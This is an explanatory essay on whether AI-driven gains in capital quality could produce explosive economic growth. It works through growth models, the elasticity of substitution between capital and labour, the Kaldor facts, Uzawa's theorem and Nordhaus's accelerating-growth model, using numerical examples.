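# Whether AI-driven improvements in capital quality could produce explosive economic growth

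## What capital quality and explosive growth mean

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown slowly and steadily since 1900, by about 2 per cent a year, according to Davidson (2021) in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Explosive growth is far faster, enough to double the whole economy every few years. One argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause it is based on the rapid improvement of computers. Computers are capital, meaning produced inputs that last, just as factories and lorries are, but they improve much faster than the economy grows. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, according to Nordhaus (2017) in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*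 Whether such improvement could make total output accelerate depends on how capital combines with the other inputs to production.

### Output, capital and labour

Most growth models start from a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The version that matters here, which Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use throughout their survey of the field, is

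Y = F(AK, BL).

Y is output, everything the economy makes in a year, treated as a single good. K is capital, and L is labour, the work that people do. A and B stand for technology. An increase in A, called capital-augmenting progress, has the same effect as adding capital, and an increase in B, called labour-augmenting progress, has the same effect as adding workers. More concretely, A can also be read as capital quality, the productive service that a unit of capital gives for each unit of output spent on building it. Quality therefore rises when a server of a given price gets faster or a server of a given speed gets cheaper. The product AK is effective capital.

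Later sections rely heavily on two properties of F. Under constant returns to scale, doubling both effective capital and effective labour doubles output. Under diminishing returns, adding more of only one raises output by less and less. For example, each extra server adds less output if the number of technicians looking after the servers stays the same.

Capital grows through saving and shrinks through depreciation:

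change in K per year = sY − δK.

Here s is the fraction of output that people save and invest, and δ is the fraction of the capital stock that wears out in a year. If output is 100, capital is 300, people save 21 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out, then the stock gains 21, loses 15 and ends the year 2 per cent larger. Labour has no such equation, because higher output can be invested in more machines for the next year but can't be turned into more workers in the same way. Most arguments for explosive growth depend on this difference.

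### More machines, better machines and new tasks

Suppose the owner of a data centre with 1,000 servers buys another 1,000 of the same kind. This is capital accumulation, which doubles K and leaves A unchanged. If the owner instead replaces the old servers with 1,000 new ones that cost the same and compute twice as fast, A doubles and K is unchanged. Effective capital, AK, doubles in both cases. The owner could also keep the existing servers and install software to answer customer complaints that call-centre staff used to handle. The servers would then take over a task from people without any change in their number or speed.

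A task is a piece of work that production needs, such as driving a van or checking an invoice. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) arrange all the tasks in the economy along a line, with a cut-off point separating those machines can do from those only people can do. They call making machines more productive at tasks they already perform the deepening of automation, which is mathematically the same as a rise in A. Automation proper moves the cut-off so that machines can do more of the tasks. They criticise economists, including Nordhaus, who represent automation as a rise in A, because better capital can never lower wages in such models, whereas wages can fall when machines take over tasks.

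The distinction is less clear in real AI systems, since a new one may handle old queries more cheaply and also handle some that used to need a person. The simple production function also treats every improvement as reaching all machines at once, because A multiplies the whole capital stock. A software update can do roughly that, but a faster chip helps only those who buy it.

### Who gets the income, and how easily machines replace people

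A factor share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of one kind of input. The labour share goes to workers, and the capital share goes to the owners of capital. Under competition, these shares reflect technology as well as the distribution of income.

Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines and produces 300 million dollars of output a year. Each machine earns its owner 1 million, so capital's share of output is one third. Competition pushes a machine's earnings towards its marginal product, the output that one more machine would add, because a firm that paid less would lose the machine to a rival and a firm that had to pay more would give it up. One more machine, which is 1 per cent more capital, therefore adds 1 million to output, or a third of 1 per cent. The capital share thus equals the percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more capital. Capital enters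 the formula only as the product AK, so a 1 per cent improvement in the quality of all 100 machines has the same effect. An input with a small share therefore adds little to growth, however fast it improves, unless its share rises.

Economists cannot observe that percentage response directly, so Nordhaus uses capital's share of income in its place. This substitution is accurate only to the extent that markets are competitive. Where firms have market power, part of recorded capital income is monopoly profit, which is a poor measure of what another machine would produce.

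Whether an input's share rises or falls as the input becomes abundant depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the cost of hiring machines falls by 1 per cent relative to wages and σ is 2, firms use 2 per cent more machines per worker, so their spending on machines relative to labour rises by about 1 per cent. If σ is 0.5, they use only half a per cent more machines per worker, and relative spending on machines falls by about half a per cent. Inputs are gross substitutes when σ is above one and gross complements when it is below one. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the difference with consumer goods. People spent a smaller part of their incomes on food as it became plentiful, because other goods replace food badly, but a larger part on factory-made goods as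 those became plentiful, because they replace handmade goods well.

The usual formula for studying this holds σ fixed and so bears the name constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number a, between zero and one, is the weight of capital in production. Better machines raise A, while automation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo show, raises a. When σ is one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a(BL)^(1−a), in which capital's share stays at a regardless of the quantities of capital and labour.

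A numerical example shows how strongly the formula's result depends on σ. Output starts at 1 with a capital share of one third, and effective capital grows while effective labour stays fixed.

| σ | Output after AK doubles | Capital share | Output after AK rises 100-fold | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 20% | 1.49 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.26 | 33% | 4.64 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 41% | 16.00 | 83% |

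The three economies have similar output after a doubling but very different output after a hundredfold increase. With σ at 0.5, more or better capital cannot lift output above 1.5, because labour has become the bottleneck, an input that production needs but cannot easily replace or quickly improve. With σ at 2, output can keep rising without limit as capital increases or improves.

### The Kaldor facts

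In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed what he took to be the regularities of growth in capitalist economies, now called the Kaldor facts. Output per worker and capital per worker grow at steady rates. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the division of income between profits and wages show no long-run trend. Economists still treat matching these facts as a minimum requirement for a growth model. A balanced growth path is one on which they all hold, with constant growth and factor shares.

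Kaldor offered no systematic data. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, examined postwar data for the United States and Britain and found that the facts hold as a first approximation. In the American data, capital is worth around 2.9 times a year's output and earns a gross return of around 11 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a capital share of about 32 per cent. There are notable exceptions: growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, the ratio of capital to output has risen in Britain, largely because of house prices, and labour's share has fallen in the United States since 1990. That fall has continued. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that, on another official measure, labour's share fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series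 began in 1947.

Herrendorf and colleagues compute the Kaldor ratio of capital to output at current prices. If a company spends the same share of its revenue on servers every year, the value of its servers stays steady relative to its revenue, while the computing it gets from them multiplies. The Kaldor ratio can therefore stay constant while the quantity of effective capital grows rapidly.

### Four paths for growth

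An economy can depart from the Kaldor pattern of growth in several ways, which writers on AI do not always distinguish. The four economies compared below each start with an output of 1.

The first keeps growing at 2 per cent a year and doubles every 35 years. Rich countries have stayed near this path. The July 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* put American output growth close to its historical average.

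Another economy's growth rate jumps from 2 per cent to 10 per cent a year and stays there. The economy now doubles about every seven years, but it still grows at a constant rate. The Industrial Revolution was roughly this kind of change, though slower.

In an economy with accelerating growth, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. For example, the rate might start at 2 per cent and double every 15 years, to 4 per cent, then 8, then 16. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type I growth explosion. Nordhaus's accelerationist scenario is an example, driven by steady improvement in information capital (computers, communications equipment and software).

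The most extreme path is a finite-time singularity, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type II explosion. The growth rate rises with the level of output, not just with time. Suppose output starts at 1 and the growth rate is always 2 per cent times current output. The first doubling takes 25 years. The economy is then growing twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. The doubling times keep halving, and their sum approaches 50 years. Output follows Y = 1/(1 − 0.02t), where t is the number of years elapsed, and grows without limit as t approaches 50.

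| Path | Growth rate, year 25 | Output, year 25 | Growth rate, year 45 | Output, year 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% | 2% | 1.6 | 2% | 2.4 |
| Jump to 10% | 10% | 11 | 10% | 73 |
| Rate doubles every 15 years | 6.3% | 2.6 | 16% | 21 |
| Rate rises in step with output | 4% | 2 | 20% | 10 |

The economy whose output is heading for infinity is poorer after 45 years than the one that jumped to 10 per cent growth, and overtakes it only in the last six months. Trammell and Korinek point out that physics rules out both infinite output and exponential growth for ever. They take the serious claim to be that an economy might resemble one of these paths for a time, until land, energy or something else runs short.

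Capital quality helps determine which path an economy takes. If machines can do all the work, output is AK, where K is the stock of capital. In a later paper under the same title, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is one half, people invest a fifth of output and nothing wears out, capital and output both grow by 10 per cent a year indefinitely. If A then rises to one, growth rises to 20 per cent. Growth stays at this higher rate if quality is then fixed, but keeps rising if quality keeps improving. A singularity also requires rising output to speed up the improvement in quality.

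The threshold for explosive growth is a convention. Nordhaus sets it at 20 per cent a year, at which an economy doubles in about 3.8 years. He calls crossing this threshold the Singularity, though nothing becomes infinite at that point. Davidson requires the world economy to grow by more than 30 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 2.6 years. Both thresholds depend on how fast an economy grows, not on whether its growth accelerates. An economy growing at a constant 30 per cent is therefore explosive by Nordhaus's definition. The economy in the table that is heading for a singularity accelerates from the start, but its growth is below Nordhaus's threshold for 45 of its 50 years.

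## Why past improvements in capital left growth steady

Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell by 53 per cent a year, yet output per person in the richest countries has grown about as fast since electronic computers were invented as it did before. An earlier study by Nordhaus, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), shows that the amount of computing a dollar buys, after inflation, rose at least a trillionfold after 1900, with nearly all of that rise coming after 1940.

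Official statistics may have missed some of the benefit of better computers. A simpler explanation for steady growth is that computing is a small part of the economy, but this can only be part of the answer. Equipment as a whole is a large part of the economy, and tractors, lathes and aircraft also improved for decades without making growth accelerate. This is hard to explain with standard growth theory.

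### How economists measure quality

A price index for computers has to compare machines that were never on sale at the same time. The usual solution is a hedonic index, in which statisticians estimate how prices vary with speed, memory and other characteristics, then treat any price change these characteristics don't explain as a change in price at constant quality.

Suppose that doubling a chip's speed normally adds 60 per cent to its price. Last year's chip cost 10,000 dollars, and this year's is twice as fast and costs 12,000. At last year's prices, a chip that fast would have cost 16,000, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by a quarter even though the sticker price has risen by a fifth. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, a National Academies publication, reports that American national accounts have included quality-adjusted computer prices since 1985. It also describes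 important gaps in the data for software and communications equipment.

A statistician can use such an index to count capital by performance instead of by cost. A million dollars' worth of servers is the same amount of capital in any year if it is counted by cost. If it is counted by performance, the amount is a million dollars divided by the index, so when the price of servers of constant quality halves, the same spending counts as twice as much capital. Counting by cost leaves the improvement in A, while counting by performance moves it into K, but effective capital, AK, is the same either way. An economist who counts by performance will therefore attribute to investment some of the growth that an economist who counts by cost attributes to technology.

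The measured rate of improvement depends on the method and the product. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) reports that early price studies found computers becoming 15 to 30 per cent cheaper each year, and later ones 25 to 45 per cent. *The Progress of Computing* measures what the machines can do, and finds that computer power grew by close to 50 per cent a year from 1940 to 2002. If a dollar buys 50 per cent more computing each year, the price of computing falls by about a third, which is within the range of the later price studies. Chips improved faster than the computers that contain them. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the price of logic chips, at constant performance, fell by 54 per cent a year between 1985 and 1996.

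### A price index for AI hardware

The most direct recent application to AI comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, built a hedonic index for accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. They took release prices and technical data from the research group Epoch AI and estimated, in simplified form,

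log price = constant + year effect + b₁ log speed + b₂ log memory + b₃ log power use + error.

The coefficients b₁ to b₃ measure what buyers pay for better chips. The year effects measure how the price of a chip with fixed characteristics changes over time, and they form the price index. The index fell from 10.7 in 2013 to 1 in 2019 and 0.34 in 2024, a total drop of 97 per cent, or about 27 per cent a year. A dollar therefore bought about 37 per cent more AI hardware each year. The sample is small because many accelerators never have a public price, and the estimates for the early years are imprecise.

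Luduvice and Pinheiro then used the index to estimate a stock of AI capital. They started from zero in 2012, added each year's investment divided by the index, and subtracted 15.6 per cent a year for depreciation. The stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024 (in 2019 dollars), or 85 per cent a year, but it was still worth less than 5 per cent of the country's stock of structures.

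The price index is better evidence than the capital stock. The investment series used to build the stock records money flowing into AI companies, including through mergers, minority stakes and public offerings, rather than purchases of equipment. A merger changes who owns a company but adds no servers. Dividing the series by a chip price index also treats all of that money as if it bought chips, so $100 billion of investment in 2024 enters the stock as nearly $300 billion, even if much of it paid salaries.

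Luduvice and Pinheiro compare the AI boom with the earlier boom in information and communications technology. Between 1990 and 2001, the quality-adjusted price of that equipment fell by 77 per cent, or about 12 per cent a year, and the stock of it grew by 17 per cent a year. The price of AI hardware has fallen more than twice as fast. Comparing how fast the stocks grew is less informative because AI capital, unlike the older equipment, started from almost nothing.

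### Improvement beyond the chip

A chip index misses improvements in the models that run on the chips. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that hedonic methods suit AI poorly because they need a stable list of product characteristics, whereas AI often advances through new model designs or larger scale, with hardware and software improving together. The paper therefore uses the price of the finished service. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Across leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026, the price per token fell by 24.5 per cent a year. The price divided by each model's score on an index of capabilities fell by 38.5 per cent a year.

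Both trends are estimated from only 19 releases, and the 95 per cent interval for the second is wide, running from a fall of 14 per cent a year to a fall of 56 per cent. Dividing by the capability score is also questionable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the division treats GPT-5 as 15 per cent more capable. Nothing about the models justifies that ratio, and a scale with a different zero point would give a different rate of improvement.

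Estimated price declines are much larger when the standard of work is held fixed. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Better algorithms and better chips both contribute to this fall. Bontadini and colleagues report smaller declines mainly because they track the price of the leading models, while Epoch AI tracks the price of matching a standard that leading models may have passed long ago. Firms that need only last year's abilities get the larger saving.

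Growth in total computing capacity reflects both better chips and higher spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If hardware still improved at the rate in the Cleveland index, buyers would have had to raise spending by about 80 per cent a year to produce the 2.5-fold growth. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

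Even raw computing power can be a poor guide to how useful chips are. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. By all these measures, AI capital is improving far faster than the economy is growing, but no single number can serve as its A.

### Fast improvement in a small input

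The link between capital's share of income and its effect on output also holds for each kind of capital separately:

contribution to growth = share of income × rate of improvement.

An input that earns 2 per cent of national income and improves by 20 per cent a year adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. If it earned 40 per cent of income, the same improvement would add about 8 points. Cheap computing can therefore transform the computer industry while adding only tenths of a point to economic growth.

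Luduvice and Pinheiro's estimates show the same for AI. They put AI's weight in production at about 2.4 per cent, and in their model permanently halving AI's price raises output by only about 1 per cent. The weight is only a rough estimate because they had to use data on computers and peripherals in general.

Measuring the share has become harder because many firms rent AI through the cloud. Bontadini and colleagues point out that national accounts treat most of this rent as the purchase of a service, like a cleaning contract, and not as payment for the use of capital. The accounts therefore record too much capital income for the cloud provider and too little for the industries that use AI. These two errors roughly cancel in the national total, so the main problem is that the accounts obscure which industries depend on AI capital.

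Investment in information technology rose quickly in the late 1990s, and capital's contribution to American growth rose by close to a percentage point after 1995, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. That is a large effect for a rich economy, but the growth rate did not keep rising afterwards.

### Slow improvement in a large input

Equipment as a whole improves much more slowly than computers do. In *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947–2000)*, Cummins and Violante (2002) constructed quality-adjusted prices for 24 types of equipment and software and found that quality rose by 4 per cent a year. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that capital goods also became 4 per cent a year cheaper relative to consumer goods in the postwar period.

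Equipment earns a much larger share of income than computing does, so slower improvement in equipment can add more to growth. If equipment earns 15 per cent of income and improves by 4 per cent a year, it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, more than the fast-improving input above. Higher output also leads to more saving and so to more capital. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where all capital together earns a third of income, this feedback eventually raises the contribution to 0.9 points, nearly half of the usual 2 per cent growth in output per person.

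In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) calculated how much better equipment contributed to postwar US growth. In their model, a unit of output can become either one unit of consumption or q units of equipment, and q rises as designs improve. This progress is embodied, so a firm has to buy new equipment to benefit from it. Other progress raises the productivity of all inputs, including old machines. When they fitted the model to US data, embodied progress accounted for most of the growth.

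Improvements in capital therefore raised growth a great deal without making it accelerate. An input with a constant share and a constant rate of improvement adds the same amount to growth every year, so the growth rate is higher than it would otherwise be but doesn't rise. For growth to accelerate, either the share or the rate of improvement has to increase. It is harder to explain why the share should stay constant while machines keep getting better.

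### Uzawa's theorem

In 1961 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved a theorem that seems to make such constancy almost impossible. It applies when production has constant returns to scale, people build capital out of saved output, and output, consumption and capital (counted by cost) all grow steadily with constant factor shares. Technical progress must then act as if it were purely labour-augmenting. In Y = F(AK, BL), B can keep growing but A must stay constant, unless F is Cobb-Douglas.

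The CES formula shows why. In that formula,

capital's share of income = a(AK/Y)^ρ.

On a balanced growth path the ratio of capital to output (K/Y) is constant, so if capital quality (A) rises, capital's share of income has to change. If A doubles when that share is one third, the share falls to 17 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5 and rises to 47 per cent if σ is 2, so growth is not balanced in either case.

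The Cobb-Douglas function is an exception to this because its capital share is fixed. Any improvement in capital can therefore be treated as an improvement in labour that has the same effect on output. With a capital share of one third, for example, a 4 per cent rise in A raises output as much as a 2 per cent rise in B. Greenwood and colleagues assume a Cobb-Douglas function, so equipment can improve for ever in their model while the Kaldor facts still hold.

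The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is very unlikely to be exactly one. If it isn't, decades of improvement in machines should have pushed capital's share of income far up or down. The share has moved only modestly, so something else must have pushed it in the opposite direction.

### How automation can offset better machines

Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, propose that the other force is automation. In their framework, machines take over more tasks and also become more productive at the tasks they do. Together, these changes can produce balanced growth that satisfies Uzawa's theorem, even though all the progress is in capital.

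In an accounts office, for example, spreadsheets made arithmetic almost free. The office came to spend little on it compared with the wages of the people who checked invoices and dealt with clients, so capital's share of the office's costs fell. Software that checks invoices then raises that share again, because money that used to go to wages now goes to the software.

A numerical example, simpler than Jones and Liu's own model, shows how the two effects can cancel. Output requires many tasks that replace one another poorly, with σ at 0.5. Machines do a fraction m of them and people do the rest. If capital is spread evenly over the machines' tasks and labour evenly over the others, then

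1/Y = m²/(AK) + (1 − m)²/L.

The squares appear because machines do more of the tasks when m is higher, and each of those tasks also gets less capital. Capital's share of income is the first term divided by the total, which equals m²/(A × K/Y).

At first, machines do half the tasks, capital is worth three years of output, and capital earns one third of income. The number of workers stays fixed, and after every change, saving brings capital back to three years of output, as the Kaldor facts require.

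| Change | Tasks done by machines | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 33% |
| Quality doubles | 50% | 1.25 | 17% |
| Automation spreads | 71% | 1.46 | 67% |
| Both | 71% | 2.91 | 33% |

Doubling the quality of machines halves capital's share, while automating another 21 per cent of tasks doubles that share. When both happen, the share stays at one third and output rises by far more than it would from either change alone. Either change alone is of limited use because people would still do half the tasks or the machines would still be poor.

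The last row also satisfies Uzawa's theorem. The ratio m²/A is the same as at the start, so a given quantity of capital contributes to the formula as it did before. The whole gain comes through the labour term, because the same workers now concentrate on 29 per cent of the tasks instead of 50 per cent. An economist who saw only total output, capital and labour would conclude that each worker had become 2.91 times as productive and that capital had not improved.

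Jones and Liu say their framework can address the limited macroeconomic impact of computing. The impact can be limited if computing is a poor substitute for other inputs. Suppose computing initially earns 2 per cent of income and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with everything else. If the quantity of computing then rises without limit while other inputs stay fixed, output can rise by only about 2 per cent in total, and computing's share of income shrinks towards zero.

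In practice the share has not vanished, because people kept finding new uses for computers, from payroll to typesetting to navigation. Each new use adds some tasks in which more computing is still valuable. On this account, the long-run contribution of computing depends more on how quickly computers take over tasks they could not do before than on how quickly old calculations get cheaper.

### When the offset would fail

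The framework shows that automation and capital quality can balance, but it doesn't show that they must. Some economic pressure pushes them toward balance, because the next task becomes more profitable to automate as machines improve and wages rise. But this pressure won't necessarily produce the exact amount of automation that keeps capital's share constant, and it depends on engineers being able to automate the task.

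The balance in the example ends when machines do all of the tasks, which happens once their quality has quadrupled. It can last longer if machines start out bad at each newly automated task. In the example, a task at which machines are a quarter as productive absorbs twice as much capital, so crude machines in new tasks can support capital's share while older machines become very cheap.

If automation continues but capital quality improves more slowly, capital's share of income rises and growth weakens. This pattern resembles recent American experience, and Jones and Liu also apply their framework to the declines in productivity growth and labour's share of income. A rising capital share alone therefore does not show that growth is about to accelerate.

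Improvements in capital quality can produce explosive growth only if machines take over nearly all tasks while their quality keeps rising. Once machines do everything, output equals AK, where A is their quality and K their quantity, and the growth rate rises with A, as in Trammell and Korinek's case. If people save 21 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, machines of the original quality would sustain growth of only 0.25 per cent a year, and firms would rather keep employing people. Machines four times as good would sustain 16 per cent.

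The offset also fails if machines replace people easily enough for σ to exceed one. Better machines then raise capital's share instead of lowering it, and automation raises it too. Improvement at a constant rate would add more to growth each year, because it would apply to a growing part of the economy.

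## How steadily improving capital can make growth accelerate

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is above one, steady improvement in capital adds more to growth each year. In Nordhaus's growth model, which is based on this mechanism, growth accelerates even though capital improves at a constant rate.

Nordhaus started from the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person could do, but he didn't expect productivity to grow much faster. He assumed that savers would supply capital at a nearly constant rate of interest and that capital's share of income would stay about the same, so workers would receive almost all the gains. Nordhaus rejects the assumption of a constant share. If computers can do everything people do, capital's share should rise towards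 one, and growth should speed up.

### The growth equation

The model has one good, which people either consume or turn into capital. Capital here means information capital, and Nordhaus counts every other input as labour. Output and capital follow

Y = F(AK, L)

change in K per year = sY − δK.

The saving rate s is constant, labour grows at a constant rate n, and capital quality A grows at a constant rate h. All technical progress takes this form. If α is capital's share of income, then 1 per cent more effective capital raises output by α per cent, and 1 per cent more labour raises it by 1 − α per cent. Therefore

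growth of Y = α(h + growth of K) + (1 − α)n.

The capital stock grows at sY/K − δ, which gives

growth of Y = α(h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α)n.

Suppose capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of income. People save 21 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. The capital stock then grows by 2 per cent a year. If quality improves by 10 per cent a year, effective capital grows by 12 per cent. With a fixed number of workers, output grows by a third of that, or 4 per cent.

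What happens next depends on α, and in the CES formula α depends on how much effective capital each worker has:

α/(1 − α) = [a/(1 − a)] × (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ).

The left-hand side is capital's income divided by labour's. This ratio grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, so whether it rises or falls depends only on whether σ is above or below one.

### Growth with σ below, at and above one

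With σ below one, better capital earns a shrinking share. At σ = 0.5 the income ratio falls as fast as effective capital per worker rises. If the latter rises by 10 per cent a year, capital's share drops from a third to 5 per cent in about 22 years. As α approaches zero, the growth equation reduces to

growth of Y = n.

Output per worker stops growing, although machines are still improving by 10 per cent a year.

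With σ equal to one, α is constant and the economy settles on a path where output and capital grow at the same rate. Putting that common rate on both sides of the growth equation and solving gives

growth of Y = n + αh/(1 − α).

If α is one third, h is 10 per cent and labour is fixed, output grows by 5 per cent a year. The improvement itself adds 3.3 percentage points. The other 1.7 come from the extra capital that people build with the extra output.

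With σ above one by some fixed margin, α rises towards one. Labour then matters less and less, and output comes close to

Y = cAK,

where c is a constant that depends on a and σ. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, is therefore cA, and it rises with quality. The growth equation becomes

growth of Y = h + scA − δ.

The term scA, which is the growth that comes from investment, rises at rate h, so it doubles about every seven years if quality improves by 10 per cent a year. Each year's machines produce more output, which allows investment in more and better machines. Nordhaus calls the unbounded growth rate a surprise because the only technical change in his model is steady.

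### How long the acceleration takes

Nordhaus ran a simulation to check that the result was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. He assumed a fixed workforce, capital quality rising by 10 per cent a year and σ at 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". It passes 20 per cent a year, his threshold for the Singularity, when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent.

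The income-ratio formula lets readers check the timing by hand. With σ at 1.25, (σ − 1)/σ is 0.2, so if effective capital per worker grows by 15 per cent a year, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows by 3 per cent a year. For capital's share of income to rise from a third to 80 per cent, that ratio has to rise eightfold, from 0.5 to 4, which takes about 70 years at 3 per cent a year.

The date is very sensitive to σ and to capital's initial share. In the table, effective capital per worker always grows by 15 per cent a year.

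| σ | Years for capital's share to reach 80%, from one third | From 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 291 | 606 |
| 1.25 | 69 | 144 |
| 2 | 28 | 58 |
| 3 | 21 | 43 |

The last column matters because the model is about information capital, which earns a much smaller share of income than all capital does. Starting from a share of one third means assuming that buildings and lorries improve as fast as computers. Nordhaus acknowledges that the acceleration would also come much later if effective capital grew more slowly. If quality rose by 4 per cent a year, the rate Cummins and Violante found for American equipment, and the capital stock by 2 per cent, the first journey at σ = 1.25 would take about 170 years.

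A constant 15 per cent is an approximation, because investment speeds up along with output. The next table shows results from the full model for the economy described above, with σ at 1.25 and continuous compounding. The last column gives the extra yearly output from one more unit of capital, before depreciation.

| Year | Capital quality | Capital's share | Output growth | Gross return on capital |
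|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33% | 4% | 11% |
| 25 | 12 | 50% | 8% | 27% |
| 50 | 148 | 73% | 19% | 71% |
| 70 | 1,097 | 92% | 49% | 210% |

Growth passes 20 per cent after about 52 years and capital's share passes 80 per cent after about 57, somewhat sooner than in the hand calculation. In the first row, the economy already grows at 4 per cent per worker, about twice the rate at which rich countries have grown, because all of its capital improves by 10 per cent a year. This weakness in the calibration makes the table a better guide to the shape of the path than to its dates.

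The assumption that all progress goes into capital also needs justification. Trammell and Korinek point out that research now tends to favour labour-augmenting technology because capital accumulates along with output and labour doesn't, which makes labour the scarcer input and the more profitable one to augment. Once capital can easily replace labour, that incentive reverses, and research that improves capital becomes more profitable. Nordhaus's assumption is therefore more plausible for an economy where σ is already well above one than for an economy where σ is still rising towards that level.

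### Copying machines and improving them

The acceleration comes from combining improvement with replication, in which machines help make more machines of the same quality. In Trammell and Korinek's model of an economy where machines do all the work, replication alone produces a constant growth rate, and improvement makes that rate rise.

Replication alone can sustain growth only if the machines produce enough to replace themselves with something left over. When quality is fixed and σ is above one, output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, but it never falls below cA. Growth of output per worker can therefore continue for ever if

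scA > δ + n.

The growth rate of total output then settles at scA − δ. If the condition fails, capital accumulates until new investment is only enough to replace worn-out machines and equip new workers, and output per worker stops growing.

Whether an economy meets the condition depends on how productive machines are when hardly any people work with them. In the economy in the table, a unit of capital at first produces a third of a unit of output a year. With σ at 1.25 and quality fixed at its starting level, output per unit of capital would fall towards 0.0014 as capital accumulated, because machines of that quality are nearly useless without people. Even if machines could replace people perfectly, it would fall to 0.11. Saving 21 per cent of that output would add 2.3 per cent to the capital stock each year, less than half of what is lost to depreciation.

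Once capital quality has improved enough, the economy can keep growing by replication alone. At σ = 1.25, quality has to rise about 174-fold, which takes 52 years at 10 per cent a year. If improvement stopped after 50 years, growth would drop from 19 per cent and eventually fade to zero. If it stopped after 60 years, growth would settle at about 7 per cent a year, and after 70 years at about 27 per cent. Fast growth in this economy therefore depends on machines getting better every year for the first half-century.

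The model lets old machines improve along with new ones, but the acceleration doesn't depend on this. If improvements reach only new machines, growth in the long run is scA − δ, where A is now the quality of the newest machines. The separate term h disappears, but scA still doubles every seven years.

Growth can accelerate even if machines don't replace people in every industry. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can make more machines without human help, while consumption goods need both capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas combination. If capital has a share of one third in consumption goods and the capital stock grows by 30 per cent a year, consumption grows by 10 per cent. As the quality of the machines improves, both growth rates rise. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it depends on σ being exactly one in consumption goods. If σ were lower there,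 the supply of labour would limit consumption however many machines the economy had.

### Why output stays finite

Although growth keeps accelerating in Nordhaus's model, output never becomes infinite. If A₀ is quality at a time when capital already earns nearly all income, and t is the number of years since then, output grows at

h − δ + scA₀e^(ht).

Adding up this growth over time gives

log Y(t) = log Y(0) + (h − δ)t + (scA₀/h)(e^(ht) − 1).

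The right-hand side is finite for every t. The growth rate keeps rising, but scA always takes the same time to double. A finite-time singularity would require quality to improve at an ever faster rate, as it might if rising output funded more research. Trammell and Korinek call Nordhaus's kind of path double-exponential because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The difference matters little for planning. If scA starts at 20 per cent a year and h is 10 per cent, output after 50 years will have grown by a factor about 130 digits long, which no physical economy could reach.

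### The return on capital

The return on capital is what an investor earns by turning one unit of output into capital. Before depreciation it equals capital's income divided by the capital stock, or

gross return = αY/K.

In the accelerating economy both α and Y/K eventually rise, so the return rises too. Once capital earns nearly all income, the return is about cA before depreciation and cA − δ after it, and cA grows at the same rate as quality. In the table the return rises from 11 per cent to 210 per cent. If only new machines improve, better models also reduce the value of existing machines by about 10 per cent a year. This lowers the return to their owners by a fixed amount, but it still rises.

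Nordhaus states in both the 2015 version of his paper and the 2017 revision that the return on capital and real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) fall to zero as growth accelerates. This contradicts his own growth equation, in which output per unit of capital (Y/K) rises without limit.

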